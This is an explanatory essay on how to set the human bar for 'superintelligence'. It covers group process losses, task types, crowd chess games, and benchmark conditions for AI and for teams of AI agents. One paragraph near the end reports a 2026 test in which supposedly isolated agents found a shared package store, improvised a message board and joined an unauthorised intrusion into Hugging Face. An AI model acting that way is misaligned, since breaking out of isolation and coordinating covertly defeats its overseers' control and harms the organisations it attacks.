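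In 14% of cases, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Their answers were therefore worse partly because they chose badly among their own solutions. Groups tried more solutions than individuals did, and more varied ones, but their best was no better than what the top individuals found. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but can't tell which is right.

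This study measures efficiency by elapsed time, not total labour. Three people who finish a task in four minutes have used twelve minutes of labour, and two of them could have done something else if the third had worked alone. The result supports using a group when someone needs one answer quickly, but gives much less support for it when they have many such problems and want to solve as many as possible.

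*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with the same kind of task. In the study, 85 people, mostly students, worked alone or in groups of three on video calls. On easy problems, groups scored 100% of the maximum and individuals 94%. On harder ones, groups scored 90% and individuals 94%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Each of the two group conditions had 21 people, and so only seven groups, but the analysis counted every member as a separate result. The "hard" problems involved just eight students and six rooms, and the study included no nominal groups. Still, the way people worked together might explain part of the reversal. One person shared a screen for the whole group, which probably made it hard to divide the work and easy for the other two to do little.

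*The Task Space*, a larger experiment, suggests that neither pattern holds generally. It tested 1,231 people, alone or in groups of three or six, on 20 tasks at three levels of complexity. Groups beat a random member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size, but beat the best member in only 26%. Their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. Complexity again helped groups on the room assignment task, at least compared with an average individual, but groups fared worse as a whack-a-mole game got harder.

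*The Task Space* also found that groups did relatively well at creative tasks, which seems to contradict the brainstorming research. The results differ because the studies pool individuals' results differently. When asked to find ways to sort foods, groups had 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual in a nominal group. Brainstorming researchers instead combine everyone's ideas and remove duplicates, so three equally productive people with no overlap would have three times as many ideas as one. A group can therefore have more ideas than the best individual but fewer than all the individuals combined.

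### Why the readings have no fixed order

The three readings have no fixed order of difficulty, because a real group can do better or worse than separate attempts. Ideal coordination always does at least as well as a real group.

An AI that had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment and came up with 80 different ones would beat Diehl and Stroebe's groups around a table, which averaged 56, but lose to four people working apart, who had 106 between them. On the letters-to-numbers problems, an AI could need fewer trials than the best of four people working separately but more than a group of four. So a result in which an AI beat "a team of humans" doesn't show whether it would have beaten the same people working separately, or vice versa.

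The gap varies in size as well as direction, so no single correction would convert a score under one reading into a score under another. In brainstorming, the gap is about a factor of two. In room assignment, real groups and the highest-scoring individuals differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The hidden-profile experiments show that real groups can fall very far below ideal coordination.

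### From three people to eight billion

Some of the causes of these results probably apply to humanity as well. Researchers who follow each other's work closely can settle on the same approach too early, as the route-finders did, and rare facts are even easier to overlook among millions of people than among four. Bernstein and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory usually have breaks between conversations. This is mildly encouraging for the as-organised reading, because contact with breaks produced the best results in their experiment.

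Waiting for a turn should matter less in large populations, because they don't hold one conversation. Millions of people can write at once, although somebody still has to find time to read the results. Diehl and Stroebe cite an experiment in which real groups fell further behind nominal ones as they grew from five to nine members, and extending that trend would make a single conversation among a billion people hopeless.

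Most of the laboratory groups were strangers who met for less than an hour and had no leader. They also lacked managers, journals and markets, which exist partly to reduce process losses. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that a leader who could decide when to submit would have saved their groups time. AI Impacts mentions a 2015 study in which groups that had worked together before detected deception better than newly formed ones. But institutions also cause losses that a short experiment can't show, for instance through the prestige incentives that keep researchers submitting to the same journals. It isn't obvious whether experienced organisations have smaller process losses overall than small groups of strangers.

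The separate-attempts score also rises with population, because the best of eight billion people is far more exceptional than the best of three. In the letters-to-numbers study, by contrast, groups of more than three did no better than groups of three. For a puzzle that one person can solve, the best separate attempt may therefore overtake ordinary teams as the population grows, unless the teams can find and recruit that person.

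The choice of tasks, by contrast, leads these experiments to understate the advantage of organised groups. Almaatouq and colleagues chose a task that people could do either alone or together, so that they could compare the two. *The Task Space* also used short, self-contained tasks that need little training. Such experiments leave out work like running a hospital or developing and testing a vaccine, where even the best person working alone would achieve almost nothing. For work of that kind, humanity as it is organised now far outperforms people working separately, by a margin that no laboratory study of small groups could have measured.

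## Which tasks must an AI win, and how far above the best expert is the bar?

How far the bar set by all of humanity combined lies above the best expert depends mainly on how people's contributions to a task combine. A removal firm with a thousand workers can empty hundreds of houses in a day, but a chess club with a thousand members choosing moves together may play little better than its champion.

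Steiner, who wrote the equation for process loss, also sorted tasks this way. A set of teaching notes, the University of Oregon's *Task performance*, compares the group's result with its members' for most of his types:

- **Additive.** The contributions add up, as in a tug of war. The group does better than its best member.
- **Compensatory.** The group averages its members' answers, for example when guessing an animal's weight. It should do better than most members, because errors partly cancel out.
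- **Disjunctive.** The group adopts one member's answer. It should match its best member if it can tell who that is.
- **Conjunctive.** Everyone has to do their part, as when climbers are roped together. The weakest member sets the result.
- **Discretionary.** The group decides for itself how to combine contributions, so the result depends on what it decides.

Steiner also separated tasks that a group can divide from tasks that it can't. Specialists help less with the second kind. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of moving a piano, where everyone has to do the same thing at the same time.

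Types like these are only a rough guide. *The Task Space* tested a different scheme, by the psychologist Joseph McGrath, and found that the advantage of groups varied almost as much within its types as across all tasks. For example, McGrath's scheme puts both constructing words and writing advertisements under generating ideas, but groups beat the best of the same number of separate workers only at the first.

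Six kinds of work are worth distinguishing in comparisons between AI and humanity: volume work, searches with checkable answers, single lines of thought, designs with many parts, problems whose clues are scattered, and collective action. Many real projects mix several.

### A thousand approaches

Volume work is the simplest case. Suppose the world has a million translators who each translate eight pages a day, and the best one translates 24. Working separately, they produce about 333,000 times as much as the best translator. Ideal coordination adds little to this total, mostly by preventing two people from translating the same page. The as-organised total is whatever clients pay for, which could be much lower. No page has to be better than the best translator's under any of these readings.

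A search is different because one success is enough. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible approaches to a problem works, and anyone who tests it will see that it works. An ordinary expert can test one approach a year. The best expert can test 20, so they have a 2% chance of solving the problem within a year.

| Who works on the problem for a year | Different approaches tested, on average | Chance of success |
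|---|---|---|
| The best expert | 20 | 2% |
| 50 ordinary experts who choose at random | 49 | 4.9% |
| 50 ordinary experts who divide the approaches | 50 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 ordinary experts who choose at random | 632 | 63% |
| 1,000 ordinary experts who divide the approaches | 1,000 | 100% |

If only 50 people work on the problem today, the as-organised bar is 4.9%. The separate-attempts bar is 63% if all 1,000 experts try it, and the ideal-coordination bar is 100%.

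The number of people matters at least as much here as communication does. Going from 50 people to 1,000 adds 58 percentage points even if they never speak. If the 1,000 agree on who tests what, that adds another 37 points. Among 50 people, the same agreement adds only a tenth of a point, because they rarely choose the same approach anyway.

In general, if *n* people choose at random among *m* approaches, their chance of success is

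1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ⁿ

If *n* people divide *m* approaches among themselves, their chance of success is *n*/*m*, capped at 100%. This differs most from the chance under random choice when there are about as many people as approaches. With a million approaches, 1,000 people have about a 0.1% chance whether they divide the approaches or choose randomly. With 1,000 approaches and 10,000 people, even random choice succeeds more than 99.99% of the time.

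Real researchers read the same papers and have similar teachers, so their choices overlap more than random ones would. If all 1,000 experts pick from the same 100 fashionable approaches, their chance of success can't exceed 10%. Dividing up the full list then raises their chance by at least 90 percentage points, instead of 37.

### Go and airliners

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* contrasts a task where extra people help very little with one where they help enormously. If a corporation the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but it probably wouldn't have played far above that person's level, so it would have lost to the world champion. But Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could.

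The Go example is a thought experiment, but people have tried something close to it in chess. In 1999, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played a game against Garry Kasparov on the internet, choosing each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months. At move 54 the position was still drawn, and three of the crowd's four official advisers suggested moves that would have kept the draw. The voters had no reliable way to tell which moves were good enough, and they chose the fourth adviser's move, which lost.

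Kasparov consulted two advisers and read the crowd's discussion forum, so he didn't play entirely alone. Other champions have had mixed results. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024. A year later, Magnus Carlsen drew against 143,000, who had five coaches and six weeks. That game used a variant with a shuffled starting position, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd came within 700 votes of giving away a piece on its fifth move.

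Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that a large crowd with good advisers plays at about the level of the best player or slightly below. An ideally coordinated humanity should do better, because it wouldn't let weak players vote on moves. It would probably let a few grandmasters decide and have others check their analysis for mistakes.

Go provides one test of a team like that. In 2017, five of China's top professionals consulted each other on every move against DeepMind's program AlphaGo and lost. The world's top player, Ke Jie, lost all three of his own games to it that week. Because both lost, the results don't show whether the team was stronger than Ke Jie, but any advantage it had wasn't enough to beat a program well above the best human. The professionals may also have been able to play better than they did. Google (2017) quotes AlphaGo's lead researcher saying the day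 "wasn't really about winning or losing", and one of the five said that playing as a team took a lot of coordination.

Extra people help little in chess because each move has to fit a plan for the whole game, and each stage of the plan depends on the one before. They also can't speed up the thinking much. AISafety.info, a website that introduces AI safety to newcomers, points out that no number of people could play great chess at one second per move.

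In the most extreme version, a problem's only solution is a proof that takes 20 consecutive years of thought, and nobody can start on the second year's work without having done the first. After one year, neither the best expert nor humanity, under any of the three readings, has any chance of having the proof. An AI that thought more than 20 times as fast would have it by then and beat them all. Over a longer period, ideal coordination could help a little. If the best expert spends half her working time teaching, somebody else could take over her classes, and she would finish the proof in 20 calendar years instead of 40.

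An airliner is different because thousands of people can work on it at once. Suppose a design takes 10,000 years of ordinary engineering work. A firm with 2,000 engineers could finish in five years, whereas an engineer who worked 20 times as fast as her colleagues would need 500. Under the separate-attempts reading, nobody would finish an airliner, though some people might build a decent light aircraft. The as-organised bar is the best airliner that an existing manufacturer can make. Ideal coordination would raise the bar further, since rival manufacturers would share their test data and recruit the best specialists from other industries.

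Some of the work is conjunctive, because one bad part can bring down the aircraft. If a design has 1,000 critical parts and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that every part is right is only 37%. Manufacturers therefore need people to check each other's work as well as do their own.

No part of the aircraft has to be better than the best specialist could make it. An AI could therefore match an ideal firm if it equalled the best specialist in every field and worked fast enough to fit all the parts together.

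According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, because nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgement into something better, as prediction markets do with forecasts. Corporations are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee. If this is right, an AI that can out-plan the best human strategist can probably out-plan large organisations too, although it may still be far behind them at making things.

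### Could ten thousand average physicists have found general relativity?

AISafety.info similarly claims that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. It gives no evidence, and the claim can't be tested directly, but historians and physicists have considered what would have happened without Einstein.

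Einstein's route to general relativity was less direct than it looks. In an opinion piece for UNSW (2015), the astrophysicists John Webb and Darren Dougan trace it from an idea in 1907, that a falling person doesn't feel their own weight, to the finished theory eight years later. In between, Einstein spent years learning the mathematics of curved spaces with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, and published several papers that contained errors or led nowhere.

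The mathematician David Hilbert is the person most often named as having nearly found general relativity before Einstein. He presented his own version of the theory on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein's final paper. But *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) explains that Hilbert revised his paper after reading Einstein's, and only then wrote the equations in Einstein's form. His work is therefore weak evidence that anyone else was about to find the theory independently, and he was far more capable than an average scientist.

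Other physicists were trying a simpler approach, adding gravity to special relativity without curving space and time. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) argues that this was consistent with all the data until 1919, when Arthur Eddington measured how the Sun bends starlight. That is probably too generous. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and *Einstein's impact on the physics of the twentieth century* notes that the best-known simple theory, by Gunnar Nordström, shifted the prediction in the wrong direction. Still, physicists could blame the discrepancy on unseen matter near the Sun. Eddington made his measurement to test Einstein's prediction, so without Einstein he might have had no reason to make it. Ten thousand physicists could easily have settled on a simpler theory and kept it for some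 time.

Estimates of how much longer general relativity would have taken without Einstein vary widely. Carroll, in *Why general relativity would've been discovered without Einstein*, thinks it wouldn't have taken much longer, although he says hardly anyone was competing with Einstein. The physicist Hans Ohanian puts the delay at about twenty years. *Space-time Philosophy Reconstructed via Massive Nordström Scalar Gravities?* (2015), which quotes him, allows for thirty. Webb and Dougan think it might have taken many decades but would have come no later than 1979, when astronomers first saw two images of one quasar, which only curved space could explain.

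Ohanian expects that physicists would have reached the theory through quantum mechanics, by treating gravity as a field with its own kind of particle. Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down the equation for such a field in 1939, leaving out its effect on itself. According to *Einstein's Equations for Spin 2 Mass 0 from Noether's Converse Hilbertian Assertion* (2016), physicists had derived Einstein's full equations this way by the 1970s. Einstein had written that finding them without his principle of general relativity would be "practically impossible". The later physicists' success doesn't quite refute him, because they knew what equations they were looking for.

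Carroll lists Planck, Bohr, Heisenberg, Schrödinger, Dirac and many more as contributors to quantum mechanics. The same theory of gravity could therefore have come either from one person's thinking or, decades later, from the accumulated work of a whole profession. Whether a problem needs one exceptional mind seems to depend partly on how soon someone wants the answer.

The claim about the ten thousand physicists is therefore plausible if they had only the eight years that Einstein took, and much less plausible if they had fifty. It is hard to be more confident than that. Pauli and the others who developed the quantum route were far above average, so we can't tell from the history of physics what average physicists would have done. On the other hand, the profession in 1915 was much smaller than ten thousand people, and few of them were working on gravity.

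Even if the claim is true, it doesn't mean that one person can outperform humanity. Unlike the group of ten thousand average physicists, humanity in 1915 included Einstein, so his theory counts toward humanity's score under all three readings.

### Two clues held by different people

Suppose that, in the problem with 1,000 approaches, using the right approach requires knowing two particular facts. One of the 1,000 experts knows only the first, another knows only the second, and the rest know neither. If they work separately, none of them, including the best expert, can solve the problem, however long they try.

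With ideal coordination, the experts could solve the problem within a year by talking to each other. A group of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible pairs, so if 500 pairs talk at a time, for an hour each, everyone will have met everyone else after 999 hours, about half a working year. The two people with the facts are certain to meet, but they still have to mention the right facts and see that they fit together. For a million people, the same procedure would take about 500 years, so a larger group would need a way to search for the right person.

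The as-organised bar depends on how people meet now. If each expert has 30 long conversations a year with randomly chosen colleagues, the chance that the right two meet is 3%. The real chance could be much lower, because people mostly talk to others in their own field. Researchers who knew about fish oil and those who knew about Raynaud's disease might have gone their whole careers without meeting.

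### Stopping an epidemic

Some tasks require many people to act, even when one person knows what to do. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others when nobody is immune, and a vaccine gives complete protection. The outbreak shrinks once more than two thirds of people have had the vaccine, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. The best epidemiologist can work out that threshold in a minute, but reaching it requires most of the population to get vaccinated.

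If people decide separately and half of them get vaccinated, each case infects 1.5 others, and an outbreak that starts with 100 cases grows to about 5,800 new cases in its tenth round of infection. If they cooperate and 70% get vaccinated, each case infects 0.9 others, so the tenth round has about 35 new cases and the outbreak eventually dies out.

Humanity has sometimes coordinated very well through its existing institutions. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, after a vaccination campaign that involved most of the world's governments. But eradication is a conjunctive task, meaning that every region must succeed, because a disease that survives in one can spread back to the others. Polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, but the wild virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025. With ideal coordination, people would presumably have eradicated it long ago.

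What an AI must do to win at such a task depends on what judges measure. If they assess only its advice, it competes with the best epidemiologists and public health agencies at planning, and the bar is much closer to a single expert's. If they count infections, the AI needs millions of people to follow its advice, so its score also depends on their cooperation. A comparison with humanity should specify whether the AI may direct humans and, if so, how willing they are to obey.

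### The bar for each kind of task

| Kind of task | Separate attempts | As organised | Ideal coordination | Ideal bar compared with the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume work | Everyone's total | What people currently get paid to produce | Everyone's total without repeats | Up to millions of times higher |
| Search with a checkable answer | Chance that anyone succeeds | Chance that one of the few now trying succeeds | Chance of success when people share out the approaches | Much higher if the search is long, slightly higher if it is short |
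| One line of thought | The best expert's result | The result of whoever has the job | The best expert's result, with helpers | Slightly higher |
| Design with many parts | Whatever one person can finish | The best existing organisation's design | The best specialists' joint design | Out of one person's reach |
| Scattered clues | Usually nothing | A solution if the right people meet | Usually a solution, if people can see that the clues fit | Out of one person's reach |
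| Collective action | The effect of each person's own choices | What governments and the public achieve now | The effect of nearly full cooperation | Out of one person's reach |

The ideal-coordination bar is the highest or tied for highest in every row. Separate attempts set a higher bar than existing organisations do for a neglected search, but a much lower one for an airliner.

### Why ideal coordination never sets the lowest bar

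The ideal-coordination reading sets a bar at least as high as any other reading does, because people who coordinate ideally can still choose to work separately. The ideal-coordination bar *I*(*x*) is the highest average score *H*(*x*, *c*) across all arrangements *c* in *F*, the set of arrangements that real people could carry out.

*F* includes the world's present arrangement, which gives the as-organised score. It also includes one in which everyone works alone until the end, which gives the separate-attempts score, and one in which the best expert does the task while everyone else stays out of the way, which gives *B*(*x*). *I*(*x*) is the highest score that any arrangement in *F* gives, so it is at least as high as each of these three.

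The proof is short but relies on some conditions. It compares average scores, because any arrangement can do well once by chance. Fifty people who choose approaches at random will occasionally find the right one in a year when fifty who divided the approaches among themselves would have missed it.

It also requires choosing the final answer the same way under each reading. In the pub quiz, the pile of sheets beat the united room on one question, but only because the host had the answers and could pick out the right guess. If the room could also hand in sixty answers and let the host choose, it would do at least as well.

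Finally, people must be able to tell in advance who the best expert is, because a team can't know to rely on someone who will do best by luck.

No similar proof shows that the bar is above the best expert under the as-organised reading, because an organisation can give the job to the wrong person or outvote the right one. That happened in the small groups that psychologists tested, and arguably in the Kasparov game.

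### Fifty times better or no better at all

The gap between humanity and the best expert depends heavily on what one measures. In the problem with 1,000 approaches, 1,000 experts who divide the work succeed 100% of the time and the best expert succeeds 2% of the time, so humanity is 50 times as likely to succeed. With the same experts but only 25 approaches, the best expert would succeed 80% of the time, and humanity could be at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed.

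The group leads in volume in either case, testing 50 times as many approaches a year as she could, provided enough are left to test. It has no lead in quality, because she would have found the same solution. It leads in time on the original problem, which would take her 25 years on average and takes the group at most one.

Success rates can't exceed 100%, so they understate large differences at the top, while volume has no upper limit. Quality is harder to put on a scale, but chess ratings give some idea. A team that scored 60% against the world's best player would be about 70 rating points stronger. The best chess programs are rated several hundred points above any human, so they would still easily beat a well-organised team of grandmasters that was only 70 points, or even 140, stronger than the best player.

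This partly supports Ngo's possible reply that an AI that passes one bar will soon pass the others. The bars for single lines of thought are probably close enough together for that to be true, but the bars for volume work are much further apart. An AI that had just matched the best translator's output would have to double its output more than 18 times to match the million translators. If its output doubled every seven months, as the world's AI computing capacity recently has, that would take almost eleven years.

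### What "virtually all tasks" demands

The Google DeepMind definition requires superintelligence to outperform groups of experts on "virtually all tasks". Under the separate-attempts reading, the AI would have to match everyone's combined output in volume work and their combined chance of success in searches. It would win almost automatically on many design tasks and on problems whose clues are scattered among many people, because people who never talk to each other would do poorly on them. Under the as-organised reading, it would have to make a better airliner than Boeing and price shares better than the market, but it could win easily on problems that few people have tried. Under the ideal-coordination reading, it would get no easy wins from people working in isolation or neglecting certain problems.

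An AI that is 20% better than the best expert at everything, but can do only one thing at a time, would beat every living person at every task and still fall well short of beating humanity at virtually all tasks under any of the three readings. It would win most contests that depend on a single line of thought, but lose at high-volume work and at large designs such as airliners. On the problem with 1,000 approaches, it would test 24 a year and have a 2.4% chance of success, about half the chance of 50 ordinary experts who never speak to each other.

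The result also depends on how finely work is divided into tasks. An airliner can count as one task or as ten thousand. If every bracket and cable is a separate task, nearly every task is one that a single specialist can do, and an AI slightly better than the best specialists would win almost all of them. Making the parts fit together might be one task in ten thousand, so the AI could fail it and still win "virtually all" tasks. If the tasks were whole projects, an AI that failed at this hardest part would be less likely to meet the benchmark.

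The phrase also leaves open whether humanity has to do all the tasks in the same year. Suppose there are 20 problems, each with 1,000 approaches of which one works, and 1,000 experts who can each try one approach a year. If all the experts spend a year on each problem in turn and divide the approaches, they have a 100% chance on every problem, but they use 20,000 years of expert work instead of the 1,000 available in a single year. If they have to work on all 20 problems in the same year, with 50 experts on each, their chance on each is 5.0% if they divide the approaches and 4.9% if they choose at random. An AI with a 30% chance on each problem would lose to ideally coordinated humans on every one if the humans had a year for each. If both sides had one year for the whole list, the AI would solve six problems on average and the humans would solve one.

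## What must be fixed besides coordination?

In the example with 20 problems, the same perfectly coordinated experts set a far higher bar when they had a year for each problem than when they had one year for the whole list. The definition of a benchmark therefore has to include how long people have, what tools they may use and how many take part, in addition to how well they coordinate. It also has to include the AI's conditions, since an AI can run as one copy or as millions.

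### How long do people have?

More time raises the ideal-coordination bar faster than the as-organised bar, because people need time to reorganise. Suppose humanity as organised now produces one unit of useful research a year on some problem. If people spent a year recruiting specialists and dividing up the work, they would produce nothing that year and five units each year after that.

| Deadline | Output without reorganising | Output after reorganising | Ideal-coordination bar |
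|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 years | 10 | 45 | 45 |

If people have only one year, they do best by carrying on as they are, so the two readings set the same bar. If they have ten years, the ideal-coordination bar is 4.5 times higher. The gap would exist from the start if the definition let people begin already reorganised. Real set-up times vary a lot. Vaccine makers and regulators reorganised within months in 2020, but training a surgeon can take a decade.

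A deadline means little unless a definition of the benchmark also specifies how much preparation counts. Ngo's definition gives humanity one year. He argues in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that longer projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, can almost always be split into parts that don't require understanding the whole. A commenter objected that learning a new field takes longer than a year. Another pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer some string theory questions in one second, but only because he had thought about the subject for years.

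Time limits can change whether AI or human experts score higher. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which AI models scored four times as high as human experts on two-hour research engineering tasks, but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Models have since improved a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts in TasteVal, where each attempt could use a chip for up to 40 hours.

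### What if humans build a superintelligence first?

With unlimited time and technology, people could do any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could then hypothetically always reach the level of superintelligence, which defeats the purpose of the comparison. An AI could at best match the most capable AI people could ever build.

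They prevent this by limiting the human side. To count as superintelligent, an AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. The AI must also be faster, perhaps ten times or more, so it would have about a year to do what takes the experts a decade.

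Genewein and colleagues say that these limits would prevent the experts from building a superintelligence first. History supports this. Between 2010 and 2020, with the help of steadily improving chips, the world's AI researchers got as far as GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently but was poor at mathematics. A better-coordinated group might have got further, but would have had to build a superintelligence with enough time left to use it.

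| Condition | Ngo | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 8 billion | Tens of thousands |
| Their time | 1 year | 10 years |
| Their tools | Open | Those of 2010 |
| Tasks at once | Open | One |
| The AI's time | Any amount, according to a later comment by Ngo | About a tenth of the experts' time, or less |
| The AI's copies and compute | Open | May be millions of copies; compute open |

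Neither definition is always harder to meet. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, those experts supply 300,000 years of work in a decade, whereas Ngo's group supplies eight billion years of work in one year. The smaller group has time for a proof that takes five consecutive years of thought, but Ngo's group has only one year. The smaller group is much easier to beat when the task is to produce a large volume of work, such as translations. At the same speed, 30,000 translators produce only 3% of what a million do, so an AI could beat the 30,000 and still translate far less than people do now.

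The 2010 limit is also hard to apply in a real test, because experts can't forget what they have learned since. And it doesn't restrict the AI's tools. Scientists developed CRISPR gene editing in 2012, so an AI that used it could beat the experts of 2010 at genetics because of better equipment. The speed requirement has a similar problem, because intelligence can't shorten every delay. An AI might design a better vaccine than any human team but still have to wait for trial volunteers to fall ill.

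### An AI that people can't improve on

Genewein and colleagues rejected an alternative, the "human obsolescence" definition, which depends on whether people can still add anything to what the AI does. Suppose an AI solves 60 of 100 problems alone, a large group of experts with the tools of 2010 solves 40, and the two together solve 75. The AI beats the experts but isn't superintelligent under this definition, because people add 15 solutions. If a later version solves 97 alone and 98 with the experts, it probably qualifies.

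For some years after chess programs overtook the best human players, people working with a program could still beat a program playing alone. The benchmark therefore depends on whether people are allowed to use AI.

This definition doesn't need a cut-off year for technology. People may use the AI being tested, but it competes with the same abilities, so they gain an advantage only if they contribute something themselves. If people and the AI could together build a better AI, the tested AI would meet the standard only if it could do the same alone. The disadvantage is that the bar rises whenever people get better at using AI, so an unchanged model could qualify one year and fail the next.

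### One run, 32 runs or a share of the world's chips

An AI's score depends on how many attempts it gets. Researchers call the share of problems a model solves at least once in *N* attempts its pass@*N*. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 problems.

| Attempts | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
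| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

A human group that solved 40% of these problems would have beaten GPT-5 if the model had four attempts, but lost if it had eight. The same budget can also buy many more attempts from an AI than from a person. In TasteVal, the cost of one expert attempt would have paid for 32 AI runs.

More attempts helped less and less, because GPT-5 kept solving the same problems. With an independent 29% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved 94% of them in eight attempts. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved. It solved none, and Epoch guessed that more attempts would never take it past 50%. Today's models score far higher on a single run, but the 2025 results suggest that repeated attempts can make up for unreliability much better than for a lack of ability.

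Web search seems to have helped more than repetition. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system in Epoch's collection had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs.

Ngo leaves open how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggests that a principled way to count them would be by the fraction of the world's computing power they need. He expects this fraction to be negligible in most cases, because the hard part is being able to do a task at all. AI's recent results in mathematics are consistent with this. The Navier–Stokes problem took $2.7 million of computing. Renting the world's 15 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2026 for a year would have cost about $260 billion, assuming $2 an hour per chip, or roughly 100,000 times as much.

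The fraction matters more for volume work, where twice as many copies can do twice as much. It also changes quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. An AI could therefore meet a volume benchmark only because chips and software had become cheaper, so a benchmark with a spending limit should also state the year.

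### Teams of AIs have process losses too

Testing one copy of an AI may reveal little about what that AI can do in practice. *AGIs as collectives* argues that people will have strong reasons to make many copies of even a single general AI and let them share what they learn. But a group of copies, like a group of people, can achieve less than it is capable of.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Each team got about the same total computing as the single agent. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for one agent, because members could research different sources in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%.

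The planning task shows how teams waste effort. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different members, although the recipe took no time to look up and everyone could already see the inventory. The team used computing on messages between members that the single agent could use on the task. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

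People often quote the study's estimate that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times. That figure measures the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work. By their other measure, teams failed on tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The study also used models from 2025 or earlier, and some of its results rest on only 20 tasks per combination.

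*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a much larger and looser group, the more than two million AI agents that post and comment on the social network MoltBook. The researchers posted 2,158 very hard exam questions there. 98.4% of the questions received no comments, and 0.19% received at least one comment containing the right answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the models that most often power these agents, scored 7.0% and 15.7% when they answered alone.

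The agents did much better at combining scattered facts, when they tried. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level mathematics problems, with the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. Nobody had told the agents to answer, so the study measures how they behave as currently organised. They would have done about 80 times better on the exam questions if one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered each one.

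AI agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared store of software packages and improvised a message board. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. Anyone who reports the combined results of supposedly separate AI attempts needs to check that the agents did not coordinate.

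Adding agents often has diminishing returns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the gains level off or reverse as teams grow. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence and whether adding more would help.

These losses may shrink. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate instead of relying on elaborate instructions. But such training may be difficult. OpenAI's Noam Brown, cited by Imas and colleagues, says that agents trained in teams easily fall into working independently.

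### Coordination as an ability of its own

*Organizing Intelligence* presents an economic model that separates how good workers are at tasks from how well they work together. Each human or AI has a score for each task and another for coordination. In the paper's main example, a team of *m* workers produces, per member,

*L* × exp(1.75 × *m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)ᵏ⁻¹

Here *L* is the team's competence and *k* is its members' average coordination score. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the team grows. The third is the net effect of having more colleagues, who contribute useful work but also take up attention. Output per member peaks at a team size of 1.75/(1 − *k*) − 1 and then falls if *k* is below 1, but keeps rising if *k* is above 1.

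Competence depends on two skills, coding and writing, and a weakness in either limits the team. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of these coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain from complementary skills "mosaic intelligence".

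The table compares these specialists with two AIs invented for illustration, using the same formula.

| Worker | Coding and writing scores | Coordination | Output alone | Output per member in a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 9 and 1, or 1 and 9 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 13.8 (six people) |
| Skilled AI | 4 and 4 | 0.75 | 8.1 | 11.0 (six copies) |
| Cooperative AI | 1.3 and 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 29.8 (a million copies) |

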